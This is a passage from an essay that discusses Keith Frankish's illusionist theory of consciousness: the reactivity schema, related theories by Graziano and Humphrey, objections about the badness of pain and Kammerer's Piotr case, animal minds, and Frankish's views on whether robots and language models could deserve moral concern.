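The proposal explains why feels seem hard to describe, since you can recognise a state without being able to describe it. It explains less well why the tomato seems to give you a *reddish* feel, because you could believe that a state had some simple, intrinsic property without thinking of it as reddish. Prinz raises the related difficulty that if the illusion consists of phenomenal states, illusionists have brought back what they deny, but if it consists of beliefs, it will lack the detail of experience, because we can see many more shades than we have beliefs about.

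Frankish suggests that sensory representations supply the missing detail. When you see a particular shade, your mind may represent a phenomenal property as the one that goes with *this* sensory content. The sensory state would be finely detailed but defined by its function. He calls this "hand-waving", meant only to keep the possibility open. He also doubts that phenomenal concepts are as simple as Balog thinks. People with pain asymbolia recognise pains but no longer find them distressing, so our ordinary concept of pain may have an emotional part that theirs lacks.

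### The reactivity schema

The Closer to Truth summary describes the mechanism Frankish now prefers, in which reactions such as distress are central. Suppose you burn your finger on a pan. The burn triggers many changes in you. Your attention moves to the finger, you want to pull away, you feel alarm, and you start thinking about cold water. Your introspective systems monitor these changes and form a simplified model of them, the "reactivity schema", which sums up the burn's overall impact on you and what it means to you.

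This model lets you tell other people how bad the burn is and control your own behaviour without tracking every process involved. But you don't realise you are using a model, so you mistake your sketchy awareness of many reactions for direct awareness of one simple quality, the awfulness of the pain. Frankish adds that the brain combines this information with perceptual information, so we seem to find potent qualities in external things, such as the redness of an apple.

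Frankish often compares this with what Dennett called a "user illusion". You can delete a computer file by dragging its icon to a picture of a bin, although the machine contains no bin and you know nothing about its circuits. Dennett warned that the brain contains no screen and nobody looking at one. The illusion arises because the brain's subsystems have limited access to one another, and it shows up in our judgements about our inner lives. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an informal exchange on naturalism.org, Frankish says that looking for a feel apart from the reactions is like looking for a university apart from its buildings.

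The account works better for pain than for colour. Two slightly different blues look different, though we seem to react to them in much the same way, so Frankish probably has to appeal to sensory content again. Rey, himself an illusionist, warns that some aspects of colour experience seem deeply resistant to this kind of explanation.

The last step also has a gap. We rely on simplified models of many things, such as the weather and other people's moods, without mistaking them for direct awareness of simple qualities. Frankish needs to explain why this model misleads us in this way. Kammerer's innate theory, or the general idea of a phenomenal property in the hybrid proposal, might explain it, but either would be an addition to the schema.

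### Two related theories, and the evidence

Frankish's schema resembles one that Graziano proposed earlier. According to Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain uses a simplified model of attention to control its attention, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement. The model leaves out the mechanisms of attention and represents attending to an apple as a private mental grasp of the apple's properties. A robot with such a model would report that its mind had grasped the apple, and that this grasp had no describable physical properties.

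The blog post *The response schema* (2020) quotes Frankish's proposal to supplement Graziano's model of attention with a model of our responses. This would help to explain the emotional side of experience, which the blogger also found missing from Graziano's theory. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), Graziano treats illusionism as a broad framework and describes six theories within it. But he knew of only one openly illusionist theory in cognitive neuroscience, his own.

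Humphrey also starts from our evaluative responses to stimuli. He thinks they became internal and now interact with incoming sensory signals in complex feedback loops, which seem to have otherworldly qualities when the brain monitors them. On his view, natural selection shaped this "magic show" because it gave creatures a new interest in their own existence and, in humans, encouraged belief in a soul. Frankish doesn't need a claim this strong, since a summary of our reactions could be useful even if it didn't enchant us.

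Of these three theories, Graziano's has the most experimental support. He cites experiments that link consciousness with the control of attention, as his theory predicts. These experiments are evidence for a mechanism, but a realist could accept the mechanism and deny that it explains why we believe in feels.

Split-brain patients provide a different kind of test. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains, and both halves show signs of being conscious. If illusionism is right, both halves should be able to introspect and fall for the illusion. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga reviewed the experiments in a 2016 commentary and tentatively concluded that both do. That removes a possible objection to illusionism, though it doesn't favour one mechanism for the illusion over another.

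The reactivity schema is still a sketch. Pain asymbolia fits it, since pain should seem different to someone who has lost part of the normal reaction. But realists can say that the feel itself has changed, so the condition doesn't settle whether illusionism or realism is right. Better evidence would come from finding the schema in the brain and disturbing it while leaving the reactions intact. If Frankish is right, people should then describe their pain differently but still pull away from a hot pan.

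### Eight patterns of distortion

Illusionists don't agree about what introspection gets wrong. In *Illusionism and the distortion thesis*, Gorbachev and Frankish (2025) classify the possibilities along three dimensions: positiveness, conceptuality and dispellability. A distortion is positive if it represents something phenomenal that isn't there, and negative if it simplifies what is there. Conceptuality concerns whether the mistake lies in how we think about our experiences or in some more perception-like representation of them. Dispellability concerns whether we can get rid of the mistake. Two options on each dimension give eight patterns, each a different hypothesis about how the illusion arises. They tentatively assess the patterns but don't argue for any one of them.

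Humphrey's Penrose triangle is a good model for a positive, non-conceptual distortion that we can't dispel. When we introspected, we would seem to find something that isn't there, much as we seem to see an impossible object when we look at the triangle, and this would continue even after we knew better. Jay Garfield's view is closer to a conceptual distortion. He thinks we mistake properties of external objects for properties of our own sensory systems, and so falsely believe that our experiences have phenomenal properties. If argument or meditation can remove that belief, we can dispel the distortion.

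The reactivity schema seems mainly to leave out detail. Rey's example of a child in a dark cinema helps show how an omission could create a positive impression. The child doesn't see the separate frames and takes the cartoon creatures to be real. But the child's visual system also represents movement, which is more than failing to notice frames. Frankish has to say what in introspection plays the role that representing movement plays in the cinema.

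### Does everyone have the illusion?

Mandik doubts that there is a widespread illusion to explain. He argues that illusions are systematic, meaning that the same situation reliably misleads people. But most people outside philosophy departments, when they attend to their experiences, would call them ordinary. They wouldn't say they had found anomalous properties that science can't explain.

Frankish concedes that introspection alone does not produce this judgement. People first have to learn the language game of talking about feels, though he thinks this is common and that children invent parts of it themselves. With that background and a little reflection, he says, people reliably come to believe in phenomenal properties and to see a hard problem. He compares this to the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which a prize is behind one of three doors. After you choose a door, the host,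 who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door that you didn't choose. Most people think switching to the remaining door makes no difference, although it doubles their chance of winning. People need some grasp of probability to make this mistake, but it is still a systematic illusion.

The comparison shows that an illusion can depend on learning. But it also makes it less likely that the judgement itself is hardwired, as Frankish sometimes suggests it may be. He can still say that everyone's introspection gives a simplified picture of the brain and only some people go on to draw the philosophical conclusion. Surveys could test his claim that people *reliably* draw it after a little reflection, but he cites none in his reply to Mandik.

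## Which beings can suffer if illusionism is true?

Galen Strawson calls the rejection of phenomenal properties "the Denial". In 2019 he wrote that if the Denial is true, there is no joy or suffering, and despite all the torture, famine and bereavement in history, "no one has ever really caused anyone any pain". Frankish thinks illusionism has no such consequence. He agrees that if it did, illusionists should be cautious about advocating it, because the view would be troubling and they could be wrong.

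Frankish mainly compares illusionism to Hippocrates' view of epilepsy, which the ancient Greeks called the "sacred disease". When Hippocrates proposed that epilepsy was not a divine affliction, he wasn't callously denying that people had seizures. Strawson replies that illusionists are just attaching the word "consciousness" to something else. Frankish answers with examples. If someone punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much and has learned to call "pain". An injured, whimpering dog is in a state of this kind too. Realists and illusionists can agree on such cases before they argue about what pain is. A realist can't settle that argument by stipulating that pain is irreducibly subjective, just as a priest couldn't settle what epilepsy is by stipulating that it comes from a god.

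This is a good reply to the charge that illusionists deny pain. But people who thought a god had sent a seizure were adding a theory about the cause of something they could see, whereas Strawson doesn't think of the feel of pain as a theory about the pain. He could accept that the punched man is in a state both sides recognise, and still say that if this state has no feel, nothing about it calls for pity. Frankish therefore also has to explain why pain, as he understands it, is bad.

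### What makes pain bad

Many realists say that pain has an intrinsic nastiness that anyone in pain is directly aware of. Frankish thinks this is hardly a substantive answer. He sketches an account on which pain is bad because of how it affects us. Severe pain gives us a powerful sense that something is harming part of the body. It seizes our attention, disturbs our thoughts and creates an overwhelming desire for relief. We become helpless, restless and afraid. On this account, the badness of pain lies in these reactions, not in a feel that causes them.

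Frankish still calls pain intrinsically bad, but he means only that it is bad in itself, not because of what it leads to. A functional state can be intrinsically bad in this sense. He also thinks we are justified in believing that our pains are bad, because the reactions that make them bad reliably produce that belief. Someone in pain can't list all these reactions, so she just says it feels bad.

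A realist will ask why aversive reactions are bad. Fear and restlessness seem bad to most of us partly because of how they feel, and Frankish has to give a functional account of them too. He could answer that every explanation of badness stops somewhere, and that the realist's explanation stops at a nastiness that she can't explain either. His account has the practical advantage that we can look for aversive reactions in other creatures.

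### Piotr and his zombie twin

Kammerer, himself an illusionist, raises a harder problem in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*. He thinks there is a strong case that phenomenal properties would matter in themselves if anything had them, a thesis he calls Phenomenal Value. To support it, he imagines Piotr, who has phenomenal states and a rare disease that wakes him every night for an hour of the most excruciating pain imaginable. Piotr can't move or speak during the hour, and by morning he has forgotten it. The episodes don't affect his later behaviour or state of mind. The hour still seems terrible, though little remains to make it bad except how it feels.

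Piotr also has a zombie twin, who spends the same hour in a physically and functionally identical state without any feel. As Frankish presents it, Kammerer's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Piotr's hour is bad because of its phenomenal properties.
2. His twin's hour is also bad, but only because of functional properties, which Piotr's hour has too.
3. It would be an "amazing coincidence" if these different grounds made the two hours exactly as bad as each other.
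4. So the two hours probably differ in how bad they are.
5. If illusionism is true, all real pain is like the twin's, so illusionists who accept Phenomenal Value will probably have to revise some of their ethical views.

Frankish responds by asking what we do when we imagine Piotr. He recalls the worst pain he has ever had, supposes that Piotr is in a state like that or worse, and adds the thought that this state is irreducibly subjective. But if illusionism is true, the pain he recalled was a complex functional state, so he has imagined Piotr in a functional state and attached a false theory to it. To imagine the twin correctly, he should imagine the same state without the theory. The theory makes pain harder to explain, but that difficulty isn't what people find distressing about pain. So the two hours are equally bad because Piotr and his twin are in the same functional state.

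Frankish says the twin's hour seems less bad because we imagine it by thinking of a few large functional states, such as desires and judgements, rather than by recalling a pain. We rightly conclude that a state containing only those would be less bad than real pain.

This answer openly assumes illusionism, so it would beg the question against Strawson, but not against Kammerer, who is asking what follows for people who already accept the view. Frankish also needs to show that the false theory plays no part in our judgement that Piotr's hour is bad. Suppose a collector treasures a painting because she thinks it is a Vermeer, and then learns that it is a forgery. The canvas hasn't changed, but she has lost her reason for valuing it. Kammerer could say that illusionism takes away our reasons for caring about pain in a similar way. But Frankish's comparison with epilepsy seems closer to the case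 of pain. Small children hate pain before they have any theory of it, and if illusionism is true, what they hate is the functional state.

Kammerer might insist that Piotr's pain must really be phenomenal and not merely seem so. Frankish answers that Piotr couldn't detect the difference by introspection, because he and his twin have the same introspective representations. Frankish says he has no idea whether the pain would be worse if Piotr were directly acquainted with it, without any representation.

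Frankish also argues that an irreducibly subjective pain might not be so bad on its own, because it would include none of our functional reactions. To imagine it in isolation, we would have to take away Piotr's tension, his racing heart, his desire for relief and even his belief that he is in pain. He would then be psychologically identical to someone in no pain, yet he would be in agony. Frankish doesn't think he can imagine this, and he certainly doesn't judge such a pain worse than having all the reactions without the subjective feel.

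However, his complaint about the zombie twin could be made about that second case too. When we imagine someone with all the dread of pain but no feel, we probably recall dread we have felt, and a realist will say that we are imagining the feel after all. Frankish also notes that Kammerer never says Piotr's pain is irreducibly subjective. A realist who thinks the feel is a brain state has no reason to think it could occur without any of the reactions.

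In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, a reply to the philosopher Leonard Dung, Kammerer (2024) says that strong illusionists could recast their discussion in terms of quasi-phenomenal consciousness. This seems a better approach for an illusionist, because it concerns the value of states that creatures actually have.

### Does a conscious being have to introspect?

If pain is bad because of the reactions it involves, a creature could suffer without being able to reflect on its suffering. Frankish now accepts this, but some of his earlier statements suggest otherwise. In 2016, when discussing split-brain patients, he suggested that a conscious subject is, very roughly, "a system that produces appropriate introspective representations of its own mental activity" and relies on these to regulate itself. In 2024, he wrote that "consciousness consists in the first-order functional processes being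 monitored". The first-order processes are those by which a creature senses things and reacts to them.

In the same 2016 reply, answering Nida-Rümelin, Frankish said that experiences such as being in pain and feeling sad share, roughly, a cluster of introspective representations and dispositions that create the illusion. This counts against reconciling the two statements by saying that the first is about subjects and the second about experiences. In his answer to Schwitzgebel, Frankish emphasises the states themselves more, though he still identifies them by the judgements they dispose us to make.

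Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish, January 24, 2017* (2017) provides similar evidence from the following year. The organisation was investigating which beings deserve moral concern, to help it decide where to give grants. According to its notes, Frankish held that if illusionism is correct, the likely distribution of consciousness depends almost entirely on what makes up the illusion. By 2024 he was saying that the illusion doesn't have the ethical role that realists give to phenomenal consciousness, and that creatures without the illusion can still have conscious experiences. His view seems to have changed, although he doesn't present this as a change of mind.

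The change matters most for animals. Suppose a crab reacts to an injury in many ways but can't represent any of its own mental states. It isn't a conscious subject according to the 2016 sketch, but according to the 2024 account, its sensitivities and reactions could amount to conscious pain, which would be bad for it. Frankish treats the ability to introspect as a further layer, which he calls introspective consciousness. This layer can make a creature's overall state worse, as when someone in pain starts worrying about her health, or bring comforts that less reflective creatures don't have, but it doesn't change how good or bad the original experience was.

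Open Philanthropy's 2017 notes also record Frankish as saying that a system has moral weight only if it has preferences about its own internal states, a condition he doesn't repeat in 2024. A chess computer may in a sense prefer to win, but that preference isn't about its internal states. It is unclear whether wanting relief from pain, as a burned mouse does, is enough to meet the condition. Many animals would qualify if it is, but far fewer would if they had to think of their pain as a state of their own mind.

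### Animal minds without a sharp boundary

Frankish thinks illusionism makes animal minds easier to study. If experiences had irreducibly subjective feels, he argues, we could only look for these feels in other creatures through the reports, reactions or brain activity that we assumed went with them, and theorists disagree about which of these signs matter. Some restrict consciousness to humans, while others extend it to fundamental particles. We couldn't trust our moral instincts either, because evolution could have shaped them only in response to physical signs. Frankish compares this view of consciousness to saying that the economic value of goods lies in some hidden essence with no fixed relation to what people will exchange for them.

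A reviewer of the 2024 paper suggested a way to test for consciousness, based on work by Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne. If consciousness is a natural kind, some underlying property should explain why its various signs occur together, much as a disease explains a group of symptoms. Scientists could then test for that property. Frankish replies that the property would be objective, and that we still wouldn't know whether a feel went with it. That is right if feels are irreducibly subjective, but a conservative realist could say that the property is the feel.

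Frankish wants researchers to record in detail what a creature is sensitive to and how it reacts. They could then build a functional profile of its experiences across a standard range of stimuli and use this to place the creature in what he calls "consciousness space". This space has many dimensions and no sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures. Some regions may contain forms of consciousness much richer than ours. Realists who believe in irreducibly subjective feels, he argues, need a sharp line, since a creature either has some inner feel or has none. He finds such a line biologically implausible, and dangerous because people may draw it to suit their religion or politics. He thinks we should ask how to care about a creature rather than whether to care about it.

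Realists have proposed similar profiles, but they treat a profile only as evidence of what an animal feels, whereas Frankish thinks it describes the experience itself. Some realists also don't need a sharp line between beings that feel and beings that don't, because they identify the feel of an experience with a brain state and can allow borderline cases. Even with a complete profile of a honeybee, we wouldn't know how much its distress should count against a farmer's livelihood. Frankish accepts this and says that no theory of consciousness could settle such trade-offs.

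He develops the view further in his 2025 article, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Walter Veit. Veit traces consciousness to a system that early animals evolved for evaluating possible actions, which let them compare very different needs in a common currency. Frankish agrees that evaluation is at the core of consciousness, but he objects when Veit writes as if an animal acts because of how its evaluations feel. This suggests an inner exchange office, the "Cartesian bureau de change" of the title, where a subject feels the value of each option and then reacts. Frankish thinks any state with the right effects would serve as an evaluation.

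In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit replies that he too thinks introspection distorts consciousness, but he sees no need to give up the word "qualia", just as biologists kept talking about life after they stopped believing in a vital force. He identifies the experience of good and bad with the valence system, the brain's system for evaluating. The two philosophers therefore disagree more about words than about which animals can suffer.

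### Robots and language models

In a 2016 reply to Rey, Frankish predicted that humanoid robots would give people conflicting intuitions. A robot that attended to things, monitored itself and behaved much as we do would strongly seem conscious while we were interacting with it. When we thought about how engineers had made it, we would feel equally sure that it wasn't conscious. He thought this conflict might lead people to revise or even replace their concept of consciousness.

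Frankish discussed machines at more length in an interview on PRISM's podcast *Exploring Machine Consciousness*, released between May and November 2025. According to the written summary, PRISM's *Keith Frankish*, he regards large language models as a red herring for both consciousness and ethics. He calls their interactions with the world "impoverished" and thinks people put too much weight on fluent language as a sign of consciousness. He also thinks building a conscious machine is not a well-defined project until researchers say which aspects of experience they want to reproduce, and to what degree.

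For Frankish, moral concern depends on a being's interests and not on what it says about its inner life. He says that to make machines that deserve moral concern, we would have to "create creatures that matter to themselves". PRISM lists some of the features he has in mind. Such a system would maintain itself, have goals that protect it, sense and act in several ways, and have rich aversive reactions that guide its attention and learning. He thinks our obligations to artificial agents may grow stronger as the agents acquire more of these features.

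This view about interests doesn't follow from illusionism. If illusionism is true, no being suffers by having irreducibly subjective feels, so a machine's claim to have them can't be what makes it deserve moral concern. But an illusionist could hold that aversive reactions are enough for moral concern, whether or not the system maintains itself, or that only beings able to reflect on their lives deserve it. A realist could also agree with Frankish that interests are what matter.

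In the interview, Frankish ties moral concern to a system's investment in its own continued existence, and it is also unclear how this fits his account of pain. A patient who no longer cares whether she lives can still be in agony. Frankish could reply that her body still works to keep itself going, which is enough investment. But in 2024 he attributed the badness of pain to aversive reactions alone, so he would then have to explain why the same reactions would not be bad in a system that did nothing to maintain itself.
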